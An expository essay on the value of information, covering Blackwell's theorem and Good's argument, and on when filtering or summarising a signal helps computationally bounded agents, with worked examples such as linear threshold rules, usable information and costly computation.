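# When Less Information Helps Computationally Bounded Agents Decide Better

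## Why more information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know every relevant fact. One of its basic results is that an agent that reasons perfectly, without spending time or effort, never does worse on average by learning more before it acts, since it can ignore whatever turns out to be useless. Philosophers, statisticians and economists found several proofs of this between about 1930 and the late 1960s, and it is now almost taken for granted.

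Unlike ideal agents, people tire and skim, and computer programs run with fixed amounts of time and memory. *Bounded agents* like these cannot carry out every rule for turning observations into actions, or use up limited resources in doing so, and they may choose better when somebody trims their input first. A doctor with ten minutes may get more from a two-page summary than from the two-hundred-page file behind it, although every fact in the summary is also in the file. Similarly, people who use one AI model to check another's work must choose whether to give the checking model the full record or an extract. The extract could never be better for an ideal agent, and the proof of that shows where a bounded agent might differ.

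### A report and a worse copy of it

Suppose a question has the answer yes or no, each equally likely, and an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. The true answer is the *state*, the unknown fact that determines which action is best. Before guessing, the agent reads a report that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. The report is a *signal*, an observation the agent makes before acting, with probabilities that depend on the state. Here, the report is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the state is yes and 0.1 if it is no. Statisticians call the rule that gives these probabilities an *experiment*, and economists call it an *information structure*.

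Now somebody intercepts the report and, a quarter of the time, flips it at random. The agent receives a correct report if the original was right and survived, or if the original was wrong and the flip happened to repair it:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

The new report is a *garbling* of the old one, meaning a signal made from another signal alone, with no further look at the state. Merging values, deleting them and adding noise all produce garblings. So does redacting or summarising a document, or running a program that reduces an image to a handful of numbers. A *filter* is a process that garbles an agent's input before the agent sees it. An editor who adds background knowledge while summarising a file is supplying new information, and the results below do not cover that part of the editor's work.

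The agent does best to guess what it reads, which earns it 0.9 on average with the original report and 0.7 with the garbled one. With no report it earns 0.5. The *value of information* is the gain over having no signal, which is 0.4 for the first report and 0.2 for the second. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the general result that, in this guessing problem, a report that is right with probability q is worth q − 1/2. Any less accurate report of this symmetric kind is a garbling of a more accurate one. Flipping a report with probability (q − q′)/(2q − 1) lowers its accuracy from q to q′. For 0.9 and 0.7, that probability is the quarter used above.

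One signal can be better than another yet earn no more in a particular problem. Liang compares one reading from an instrument that is right three times in four with two independent readings from it. Forgetting the second reading turns the pair into the single one, so the single reading is a garbling of the pair. Yet both earn 0.75 in the guessing game, because the second reading either agrees with the first or leaves both answers equally likely. The second reading becomes useful if a wrong guess loses 4 and the agent may decline to guess. The agent should then guess only when it is more than 80% sure. One reading makes it only 75% sure, so it declines and earns nothing. Two readings agree five times in eight, and when they do, the agent is 90% sure, so the pair is worth about 0.31.

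### Blackwell's theorem

So the worth of a signal depends on the decision at hand. In 1951 David Blackwell, a statistician then at Howard University, published a way to compare experiments that holds for every decision at once. In its finished form, his theorem concerns two experiments about the same state, A and B, and three conditions that always hold or fail together:

1. *Garbling.* Someone who sees only the signal from A can produce, by randomising, a signal with the same chances as B's in every state.
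2. *Feasibility.* Any pattern of behaviour that an agent can achieve with B it can also achieve with A. A pattern here is a full table of the chance of each action in each state.
3. *Universal preference.* Every agent that maximises expected payoff, whatever its payoffs and prior beliefs, expects to earn at least as much with A as with B.

When they hold, A stands above B in the *Blackwell order*.

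The proof that garbling implies the other two conditions is short. Suppose B is a garbling of A. Let P(s | x) be the chance that A yields signal s in state x, and g(t | s) the chance that the garbling turns s into t. For any rule an agent might follow with B, let r(a | t) be the chance that the rule picks action a when the signal is t.

Give the agent A in place of B. It sees s. In private, it draws a t of its own with the chances g(t | s), and then does whatever the old rule prescribes for t. In state x it ends up taking action a with chance

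Σₜ r(a | t) Σₛ g(t | s) P(s | x)

The inner sum is the chance that B yields t in state x, so the whole expression is the chance of action a in state x under B. With A, the agent therefore takes the same actions with the same chances in each state, and does equally well on average. It can copy every rule for B this way, including the best one, so its best rule for A must do at least as well.

In the example, an agent with the 90% report could toss two coins, flip the report whenever both land heads, and earn 0.7 on average. No sensible agent would do this, but because the option is available, the best the agent can do with the 90% report is at least 0.7. The whole argument rests on the agent's ability to imitate a less accurate report privately.

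The converse, which is stronger and harder to prove, is that if B is not a garbling of A, B earns strictly more in some decision problem. Liang, following a proof by de Oliveira, constructs such a problem. Every decision rule that uses A gives a table showing the probability of each action in each state, and the tables attainable with A form a closed, convex set. If B permits a table outside that set, a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates that table from the set. The equation of the surface has one coefficient for each pair of action and state, and these coefficients can serve as payoffs. With these payoffs, and with all states equally likely, the outside table earns more than any table attainable with A.

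The converse means that garbling is the only relation between two signals that guarantees the same ranking for every decision maker. Many pairs have no such ranking. For example, two tests might check for a fault that is present in half of all machines. The first catches every fault but also gives a false alarm on half the sound machines. The second never gives a false alarm but misses half the faults. If a missed fault causes a loss of 10 and a needless repair a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.25 with the first test. It is 0.5 with the second, because the best policy is then to repair every machine whatever the test shows. Swapping the two losses reverses the ranking, so which test is more informative depends on what it is used for. By contrast, a record always ranks at least as high as a filtered copy of it.

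The theorem can also be stated in terms of beliefs. The 90% report leaves the agent either 90% or 10% sure of yes, while the garbled report leaves it 70% or 30% sure. The 70% is an average of 90% and 10%, because when the garbled report reads yes, the original read yes with probability three-quarters and no with probability one-quarter. Garbling therefore pulls beliefs toward the middle. Liang proves that a better experiment in Blackwell's sense spreads beliefs further from the same starting point. This helps an ideal agent because its best achievable payoff is a convex function of its belief (in the guessing game, the larger of p and 1 − p), and spreading beliefs around the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function.

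In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved the easy direction in general but the converse only for two states, and left the remaining cases open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, then gave a new proof without that restriction.

Researchers still use the theorem to set upper limits on performance. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, applied it to groups of language models that vote or debate before answering a question. The result of a vote or debate depends only on what the members privately know, so it is a garbling of their pooled knowledge. Neither method can do better than an ideal reasoner who sees all of that knowledge, though an actual model that received it might fall well short of this limit.

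### Good's argument for looking at free evidence

Philosophers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether one should look at free evidence at all. The standard answer comes from a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was replying to a puzzle posed by A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, the chance that the horse Eclipse wins, given that the champion jockey rides it, is a fixed logical relation between two statements. The chance given the jockey and everything else about the race is another such relation, and it is just as correct. Ayer asked why anyone would then rather base a bet on the second.

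Good's answer is that the second makes for better bets. In the example, the report reads yes in half of all cases. Within that half, guessing yes is right in 0.45 of all cases and guessing no in 0.05. In the other half the two figures change places. An agent that declines to look must settle on one guess for both halves, and earns 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. An agent that looks can take the better guess in each half, and earns 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. Underneath is a small fact of arithmetic, that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums:

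max(a, b) + max(c, d) ≥ max(a + c, b + d)

The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Ahmed and Salow make a comparison with taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A government that picks the best tax regime for each region will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

This guarantee holds on average, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. It is a special case of Blackwell's result, since having no signal is equivalent to a garbling that replaces every signal with the same one. Good was not the first to prove it. Torsell traces versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, to Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and, in a related form, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

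Good extended his argument for gathering *new* evidence to the use of evidence one already has, which is what Ayer had asked about. He reasoned that evidence already in hand is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. Consulting it is therefore worthwhile, "provided that the cost is negligible".

### What the proofs take for granted

Both results also assume that the agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is their average payoff. For Good's theorem, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three further technical conditions: the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must later carry out the plans it makes now, and its prior beliefs must form a proper probability distribution.

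Both results also require *correct updating*. An agent must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it must be able to tell which signal it received. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. An observer who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either side. If the hand points at 53, the observer can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. If it points at an even position, two of the three possibilities are odd. Suppose the observer is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Without a glance, the observer gives each bet a one-half chance of winning and so buys neither. After a glance, the observer is two-thirds confident of the wrong answer, buys the wrong bet, and loses 60 cents every time.

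Some philosophers reject this description of what the observer learns from a glance. If the observer were 80% sure of the middle position and 10% sure of each neighbour, looking would be worthwhile. But the case shows that Good's conclusion depends on how well the agent can tell what its own evidence is. Agents that update by a rule other than Bayes' have no general guarantee either. According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), better data can hurt an agent with a fixed but suboptimal rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) finds that the link between garbling and payoff generally holds only for rules that are "essentially" Bayesian.

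The third assumption is that *nobody else reacts*. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses the textbook case of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's output before choosing, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6, the second can do no better than 3, and the second's profit falls to 9. The extra information hurts the second firm because the first knows about it and exploits it. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) cites Neyman's result that a player loses nothing in equilibrium from information the others do not know it has. Preferences can also make information unwelcome, since an agent that dislikes unknown odds may put a negative value on a signal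 of uncertain quality, as *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) shows. Both kinds of harm can affect an agent with unlimited reasoning power, so they are a separate subject from the agent's own limits.

The last assumption is that the agent can *run any rule without effort*. Economists call one part of this *free disposal*, the ability to ignore a signal without effort. Without free disposal, more information can hurt. An agent that has to obey a report that is right 40% of the time earns 0.4 in the guessing game, less than the 0.5 it could earn by tossing a coin. An ideal agent would do the opposite of what the report said and earn 0.6. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the same point for agents with imprecise beliefs, for whom free information can have a negative value when they cannot take the same action whatever the signal.

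Free disposal is a very weak assumption when the signal is a one-word report, but a strong one when the signal is long. Suppose A is a thousand-page record and B is the three lines in it that matter. B is a garbling of A, so by Blackwell's theorem the holder of A can do at least as well as the holder of B. In the proof, the agent "draws a t of its own", which here means that it reads a thousand pages and picks out the three lines. The filter would have spared it that work. If the agent cannot do the work, does it badly, or runs out of time, the imitation fails and the rest of the proof no longer holds.

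Defenders of the classical view reply that supposed exceptions involve a hidden effort of learning. Once that effort is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of its choice and the effort of making it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this reply as Bayesian lore. It is a fair way to account for the effort, but it does not settle whether to send the record or the three lines, because the effort depends on who does the reading. Someone with more time or better tools can read the record once, with little effort, and pass on the result. Whether the agent then gains depends on which rules it can use and on what else the filter removed.

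## How filtering helps an agent with a limited set of decision rules

Many agents can follow only certain kinds of rule. A loan officer with a scorecard adds up points and approves the application if the total passes a cut-off. A small neural network can compute only the functions that its weights can be set to produce. The set of rules an agent can use is its *policy class*. We assume for now that the agent finds the best rule in its class without effort or error, so its only limitation is that it can't use rules outside the class.

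An experiment is then worth the best average payoff that any rule in the class achieves. Let π(x) be the prior chance of state x, and P(s | x) the chance that experiment A yields signal s in that state. Let d(a | s) be the chance that rule d picks action a on seeing s, and u(a, x) the payoff. For an agent with policy class D, the payoff from A is

V_D(A) = max over d in D of Σₓ π(x) Σₛ P(s | x) Σₐ d(a | s) u(a, x)

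If D contains every possible rule, this is the payoff of an ideal agent, and Blackwell's theorem applies.

### When the agent can still imitate the filter

The proof that garbling cannot help assumes that the agent can run the filter privately and then apply a rule to the filtered signal. An agent with a limited set of rules may lack this combined rule. The proof carries over exactly when the set is *closed* under the filter, meaning that filtering and then applying any allowed rule is itself an allowed rule. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves that garbling cannot help under this condition and points out that the original argument never needed all rules to be available.

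Whether a class of decision rules is closed under a filter depends on both the class and the filter. A scorecard computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. So dropping a column, averaging two columns or changing the units cannot help someone who already uses the best scorecard, but multiplying two columns might. The class of all programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length is closed under any filter that is itself such a program. The class of programs that must stop within a million steps is not, because the filter could use 900,000 of them and leave only 100,000 for the decision.

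Filtering can also be seen as a change of policy class. It replaces the agent's class D of rules on the raw signal with the class of rules that filter first and then apply a rule from D. The filtered signal is worth exactly as much to an agent with class D as the raw signal is to an agent with the new class. *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge* (Williamson and Cranko, 2024) develops measures of information that change along with the signal in this way, which turns the usual information processing inequality into an equality. If the new class lies inside D, filtering cannot improve the agent's decisions.

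If closure fails, the ranking can reverse, but it doesn't have to, because the agent may have another rule that does just as well as the one it lacks. The exact condition comes from the separating-hyperplane argument behind the harder direction of Blackwell's theorem. Suppose the filtered signal lets the agent produce a table of actions against states that is not an average of tables it can produce from the raw signal. Then, for some payoffs, the agent earns strictly more with the filtered signal. If no such table exists, the raw signal is at least as good for every set of payoffs.

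Some severe restrictions do not change the classical ranking. Van Rooyen considers a decision maker bound by a fairness rule called equalized odds, under which people with the same true outcome must face the same chance of each decision whichever group they belong to. Suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers, and half of each group will repay. One report on whether a borrower will repay is right 90% of the time in both groups. Another is always right about the first group and right 80% of the time about the second. A lender that sees only the report and cares only about accuracy errs 10% of the time with either. Under equalized odds, the first report is as useful as before, but the lender can comply with the second only by ignoring it, and so has to guess.

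The fairness rule can therefore make a signal worthless, but adding noise to the second report still could not help the lender. Fairness restricts the results of a decision rule, meaning the table of actions against states, and an agent that imitates a filter reproduces that table exactly. If the results comply with the fairness rule after filtering, they also comply when the agent imitates the filter. A computational limit restricts how the agent gets from signal to action, and two procedures that produce the same table can differ greatly in difficulty. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

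### Two signs and their product

An example with two fair coin tosses is enough to reverse the ranking. Each toss gives +1 or −1, and the state is their product, which is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. The agent sees both coins and earns 1 for naming the product correctly. Its policy class is the set of linear threshold rules, which work like the loan officer's scorecard. Such a rule multiplies each sign by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and answers +1 if the total is above zero and −1 otherwise.

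No rule of this kind handles all four pairs. To answer +1 on both matching pairs, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0

Adding the two gives c > 0. To answer −1 on both mismatched pairs, they must satisfy

w₁ − w₂ + c ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

and adding these gives c ≤ 0. Every linear threshold rule therefore gets at least one of the four equally likely pairs wrong, and is right at most 75% of the time. The agent can reach 75% by answering −1 only when the first coin shows +1 and the second −1. Choosing among several rules at random does not help, since the result is just an average of their scores.

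A filter can multiply the two signs and pass on only the product. The agent is then always right if it answers +1 when the product is positive, which is a linear threshold rule with weight 1 and constant 0. The filter's output is a garbling of the pair, since it merges four possible signals into two, but it raises the agent's payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The filter also preserves all the information about the state. Someone who held only the product could toss a fresh coin for the first sign and choose the second to give that product. The resulting pair would have the same distribution as the original in each state. Each signal is thus a garbling of the other, and every ideal agent earns the same from both. The filter helps only by multiplying the signs for the agent, so an agent whose class also included rules that multiply them would gain nothing from it.

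The gap widens with more coins. If the state is the product of ten signs, the best linear threshold rule on the raw signs is right only about 62% of the time, while a rule that uses only the product can still be right every time.

### Usable information

How much does a signal tell an agent that can use only some of the possible rules? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure for agents whose task is to predict something. The agent sees X, assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that occurs. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The class V contains the prediction rules the agent can use. For a rule f, write f[x] for its prediction on seeing x and f[∅] for its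 prediction on seeing nothing. Then

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here E is the average over cases, and "inf" is the lowest penalty that rules in the class reach or approach. The last line is the *usable information*, or V-information, that X carries about Y. It is the value of information for a bounded agent, with the logarithmic penalty replacing a general payoff.

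Usable information includes two familiar quantities as special cases. If V contains every rule, it equals the *mutual information* of Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much an ideal predictor learns. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped spread, it equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

In the coin example, Shannon's measure gives one bit for the pair and one bit for the product, since each settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the agent must use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum smoothly into a probability. From the product, it can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the product carries one usable bit. From the raw pair, it can do no better than give both answers probability one-half every time. The pair carries no usable information at all. (A threshold on the same weighted sum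 could still be right 75% of the time. The logarithmic penalty for its confident mistakes outweighs what it gains on the rest.)

Usable information can be zero but never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the class of rules to satisfy a condition they call *optional ignorance*. If any rule in the class ever makes a prediction P, the class must also contain a rule that predicts P whatever the agent sees, and when it sees nothing. The agent can therefore see X and still make the prediction that would have been best without it, at the same average penalty. Its best rule with X must do at least as well.

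This guarantee holds only on average across cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding score for a single example can be negative, when the model would have predicted that example better without the input. Practical estimates assume that the cases used to find the best rule and the cases used to test it come from the same distribution.

Optional ignorance is closure under one particular filter, the filter that replaces every signal with the same blank. It rescues Good's theorem for bounded agents, because looking at free evidence still cannot hurt on average. It provides nothing for other filters, so it does not rescue Blackwell's ranking of one signal above another. In information theory the counterpart of that ranking is the *data processing inequality*, which holds that no function t of a signal can have more mutual information with Y than the signal has:

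I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show that usable information breaks this rule. Take a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a standard scheme whose encryption key can be public. With unlimited computation, anyone could compute either version from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any fact about the text, such as its topic. Let V be a set of ordinary language-processing programs, which can infer a good deal about the topic from the text but almost nothing from the encrypted version. If X is the encrypted message, t is decryption and Y is the topic, then I_V(X → Y) is close to zero and I_V(t(X) → Y) is well above it.

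Xu and colleagues say that computation "creates" usable information here. That description is fair if it doesn't imply new evidence about the topic, because an ideal reader of the encrypted message already had the same evidence.

The inequality can still hold under some definitions when computation is limited. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) develops a measure for computationally limited observers of quantum systems, and this measure satisfies a data processing rule. Closure suggests a reason. An observer gains nothing from processing it could have done itself, so the inequality can hold for processing within the observer's means even when it does not hold for every kind of processing. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) discusses another recent measure, "epiplexity", alongside usable information. Epiplexity divides the content of data into structure that a learner with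 limited resources can pick up and a remainder that the learner cannot distinguish from noise with those resources.

Because usable information depends on which decision rules an agent can use, the same filter can affect different agents differently. Xu and colleagues tested this on features designed to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network. On three standard datasets, the features worked well against the kind of network they had been trained against, but other kinds of network recovered more of the hidden attribute. Presumably, a filter that makes information easier for one agent to use may also do nothing for another.

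Another of their experiments used short videos of moving digits. When the motion follows a fixed rule, every pair of frames has the same Shannon mutual information, so it can't be used to distinguish neighbouring frames from distant ones. For one image-predicting network, nearby frames carried more usable information about each other, which was enough to recover the order of frames up to about eight steps apart.

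### Recoding a signal and deleting part of it

Multiplying signs and decrypting messages both *recode* a signal, rewriting it so that an allowed rule can get more out of it. People who propose filtering often mean leaving out the irrelevant parts and passing on the rest unchanged. Recoding and omission differ considerably in how much they can help an agent that already uses the best rule in its class.

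Suppose a filter always drops the same part of the signal, say the second of two columns. To match an agent that sees only the first column, an agent that sees both needs a rule that treats the first column the same way and ignores the second. Most policy classes contain such a rule. For example, a scorecard can give the second column no points. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends optional ignorance to several inputs by requiring that the agent can always act as if an extra input were constant. A simple neural network meets this requirement because setting an input's weights to zero makes the network ignore it. If the policy class can ignore the dropped part, deleting it cannot help an agent that picks its best rule, and may well hurt. In the coin example, deleting either coin lowers the linear agent from 75% to 50%, because one coin alone gives no information about the product.

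Filtering that seems to delete information sometimes recodes it. Suppose two instruments each read +1 or −1. One is always right, and the other is broken and reads at random. Each is equally likely to be the broken one, and a note attached to the readings identifies the one that works. The agent again uses linear threshold rules and must report the true value, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

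| What the agent receives | Best share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both readings and the note | 87.5% |
| Both readings, without the note | 75% |
| One fixed instrument's reading and the note | 75% |
| Only the reading that the note picks out | 100% |

With the full record, the linear agent fails on one of the eight equally likely combinations, for the same reason that it failed on one of the four pairs of coins. Dropping any fixed item lowers its score. But if an editor reads the note, finds the right reading and deletes everything else, the agent gets every combination right. The editor only deletes items, but deciding which ones to delete requires following the note to the right reading, and a weighted sum cannot perform that step. A good extract from a long file usually works the same way, because its author had to understand the file to know which lines to keep.

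A fixed deletion can help only if the agent has some further limitation. Ignoring the extra material may take effort. For example, a reader who must start at the top and stops after ten pages cannot reach a relevant passage on page 900 unless enough of the earlier pages are removed. The agent may also not yet know what to ignore. If it has to learn its rule from examples, it can pick up a false connection between an irrelevant input and the answer.

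Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, work out a small case of this. Their agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and they measure how well those beliefs predict outcomes. With two independent coins, an agent might start out mistakenly believing that the second will match the first two times in three. Before seeing the first coin, it gives heads and tails equal chances for the second, and its average penalty is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, it gives a match a two-thirds chance, and its predictions get worse, with the average penalty rising to about 1.085 bits.

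If the class satisfies optional ignorance, an agent that keeps learning eventually stops being hurt by the extra input. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, their measure approaches usable information as the data grow, and optional ignorance ensures that this limit is not negative. In their experiments on labelling the grammar of sentences, the extra input did hurt when examples were very scarce. The agents overfitted, so the rich numerical representations of words produced by BERT, a large language model, gave them less information than a simple categorical distribution did.

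It therefore matters why a filter helps. Suppose an agent's class of rules can ignore a fixed part of the input without giving anything else up. If removing that part improves the agent's decisions, the agent was not using the best rule in its class, and better training or more time might fix the problem without the filter. If recoding the input improves its decisions, the agent may already be doing as well with the raw input as its class permits.

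### Noise before a channel

Blurring can also help for a reason unrelated to the agent's limits. Engineers describe an experiment as a *channel* whose input is the state and whose output is the signal. A garbling adds noise to the signal after it leaves the channel. Blackwell's theorem does not cover noise that alters the channel's input.

Suppose an agent must identify a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It sees the state through a channel that always transmits 1 correctly but turns 0 into 1 a tenth of the time. The agent earns 2 for correctly identifying state 0 and 1 for correctly identifying state 1. If it takes the signal at face value, it earns (0.9 × 2 + 1)/2 = 1.4 on average. If the two states are swapped before they enter the channel and the agent reads the output in reverse, it always identifies state 0 correctly and makes errors only on state 1, so its average rises to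 (2 + 0.9)/2 = 1.45. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses this channel to show that processing a channel's input can shift the noise to where mistakes do less harm.

Swapping labels destroys nothing, so that result is easy to accept. Their main example is stranger, because in it the processing throws information away. The state is 0, 1 or 2, with chances 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The agent can go left, which pays 1 in state 1, or right, which pays 1 in state 2. Nothing pays in state 0. A sensor shows "low" whenever the state is 0 and "high" whenever it is 2. In state 1 it shows "low" a third of the time and "high" otherwise. The best the agent can do is go left on "low" and right on "high", which earns

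3/8 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 3/8

Now someone blurs the state before the sensor reads it. Whenever the state is 0 or 1, the sensor gets a fresh random draw from those two values, with equal chances. In state 1 it now shows "low" two-thirds of the time, and the same rule earns

3/8 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2

The blur reduces the mutual information between state and signal but raises the payoff. The original sensor was very reliable about state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference, but often confused states 1 and 2, where it does. When states 0 and 1 are mixed, state 1 sometimes produces the clean signal that only state 0 produced before.

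The agent here is ideal and knows all the probabilities. The gain is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the blurred signal is not a garbling of the original signal. A lemma by Rauh and colleagues implies that noise at the near end never produces a channel strictly above the original in the Blackwell order, so if the blurred channel is better for one decision, the original is better for some other decision.

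Whether noise enters before or after reading matters for filtering when the reader may misread the text. Editing an existing record is an ordinary garbling of that record. But the reader's eyes and memory act as a further noisy channel, and the edit comes before that channel. For example, a summary that replaces "not approved" with "rejected" helps a reader who tends to miss the word "not". Blackwell's theorem rules out gains from noise added after the reading, so it does not rule out gains from this kind of edit.

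### Filters that draw on other data

All of this applies only to filters whose sole input is the agent's own signal. A filter that also uses another source can help even an ideal agent, so its success doesn't show that the agent had too much information to process.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix example adapted from earlier work on games with common interests. A person and an AI assistant want the same thing and must decide whether the assistant should take a certain action. The state is a pair of numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and -1 if they match, and not acting is worth 0. The assistant can act at once, shut itself off, or leave the decision to the person. They cannot otherwise communicate.

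At first the person sees one number and the assistant sees the other. Their best joint plan is for the assistant to act if it sees a 1 and leave the decision to the person if it sees a 2. The person then approves on seeing a 1 and refuses on seeing a 2. This plan handles three of the four cases correctly and takes the loss when both numbers are 1, for an average payoff of (2 + 2 − 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4. If instead the person learns only whether the numbers differ and the assistant learns nothing, the assistant always leaves the decision to the person, who approves exactly when the numbers differ. The average payoff rises to 1.

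The calculation is almost the same as in the coin example, since asking whether the two numbers differ amounts to taking the product of two signs. But the new signal helps for a different reason. The linear agent already had both signs and could not combine them, whereas here both players can compute anything but neither has both numbers. The signal is a garbling of the two observations taken together, but not of the person's observation alone, because it gives the person information that depends on the assistant's number. Garber and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to filters that blur each player's observation separately, though the blurring may use a shared source of randomness. Under that restriction, a theorem of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya restores the usual result that less informative observations never raise the payoff of the best joint plan.

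The same condition appears in the standard result for classifiers. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) gives a proof that processing the data cannot help the best possible classifier. The proof assumes that the processed version contains no information about the right answer beyond what is in the raw data. A summariser that looks up the person named in a file, or compares the file with ten others, violates that assumption.

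Trained filters are a harder case because they can also supply knowledge that the agent lacks. A program that cleans up images may have learned from millions of other images, but after training, its output depends only on the image it is given. If an agent already knows how images relate to the right answers, the cleaned image is a garbling of the raw one and cannot help unless the agent's policy class is limited. An agent without that knowledge can learn something from the cleaned image that it could not have worked out from the raw one. To measure how much of a gain comes from the filter's training, one could give the agent the raw image and the same training examples, and see how much of the filter's advantage remains.

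## Costly computation, hard inference and limited memory

A loan officer with a scorecard can never multiply two columns, however long they work. Most real limits are less strict. A person or a computer can follow almost any procedure given enough time and storage, but avoids some because they take too much of either. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews two common ways to model this. One lets the agent compute as much as it likes but reduces its utility for doing so. The other doesn't reduce utility but limits computation, usually by giving the agent a fixed number of memory states.

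### Paying for computation

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), an agent sees a whole number and may say "prime", "not prime" or "pass". A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. An ideal agent always wins $1,000, because the number determines whether it is prime. Most people without a computer would pass on a large number, at least if primes came up half the time, so that a blind guess earned nothing on average.

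Halpern and Pass have the agent choose a program M. The program takes in the agent's observation t and puts out an action. Each run also has a complexity C, which can stand for running time, storage, the length of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The payoff u depends on the state s, the observation, the action and the complexity, and the agent picks the program with the highest expected payoff:

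Σ Pr(s, t) u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)), summed over all s and t

The output M(s, t) depends on the state because the agent may not know what a program will print or how long it will run. The model must therefore allow "impossible" states, such as one in which a prime number is not prime. An ideal agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, but this agent can be unsure of arithmetic.

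In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), the agent must choose its program before it sees the number. If it could choose afterwards, the best program would print the right answer without calculating anything. The number is one of 2^100 equally likely odd numbers, and the agent gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. If testing whether the number is prime costs more than the agent can win, the best program always passes.

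Suppose a helper replaces the number with "prime" or "not prime". This label depends only on the number, so it is a garbling of the number. In the first version of the bet, an agent that would have passed now earns $1,000 instead of $1.

Halpern and Pass's other main example is a safe containing a secret number from 1 to 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to an agent that learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits. If an agent has time to try 2^20 combinations, about a million, learning the first 20 digits makes it certain to open the safe. Without them, its chance of opening the safe is less than one in a million, so its expected winnings are about 95 cents. By the usual measure, though, the 20 digits are worthless, because each possible secret still has a 1 in 1,000 chance after the agent learns them.

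They call the gain the *value of computational information*. If q is the message the agent receives, the value is

E[ sup over M of E_q(u_M) ] − sup over M of E(u_M)

where u_M is the payoff from program M and E_q is the expectation after message q. By Good's argument, this can't be negative.

The formula doesn't count the computation needed to pick the best program for each message, so it suits a short hint, like the first half of a combination, better than a long file. Halpern and Pass also define a *value of conversation*, for which the agent must choose a single program in advance and any computation it uses to interpret messages counts against it. In one of their examples, correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 is worth 100, and an informant offers to reveal the number if the agent first factors the product of two large primes. An ideal agent gains 99 from this conversation, but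 an agent for which factoring takes too much computation gains nothing or almost nothing.

### A reader who can look at only part of a record

A small example shows how much a filter can help an agent with limited time to read. A record begins with a 10-bit address, followed by 1,024 bits numbered 0 to 1,023. All 1,034 bits are fair coin tosses. The state is the bit the address points to, and the agent earns 1 for naming it correctly. The agent can read any bits in any order, but only a limited number of them.

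With 11 reads, the agent is always right: it reads the ten bits of the address and then the bit at that address. With 8 reads, its best plan is to read seven bits of the address, which leaves eight candidates, and then look at one of the eight. One time in eight it has found the right bit. Otherwise the bit it found is unrelated to the state, and it is right half the time:

1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.5625

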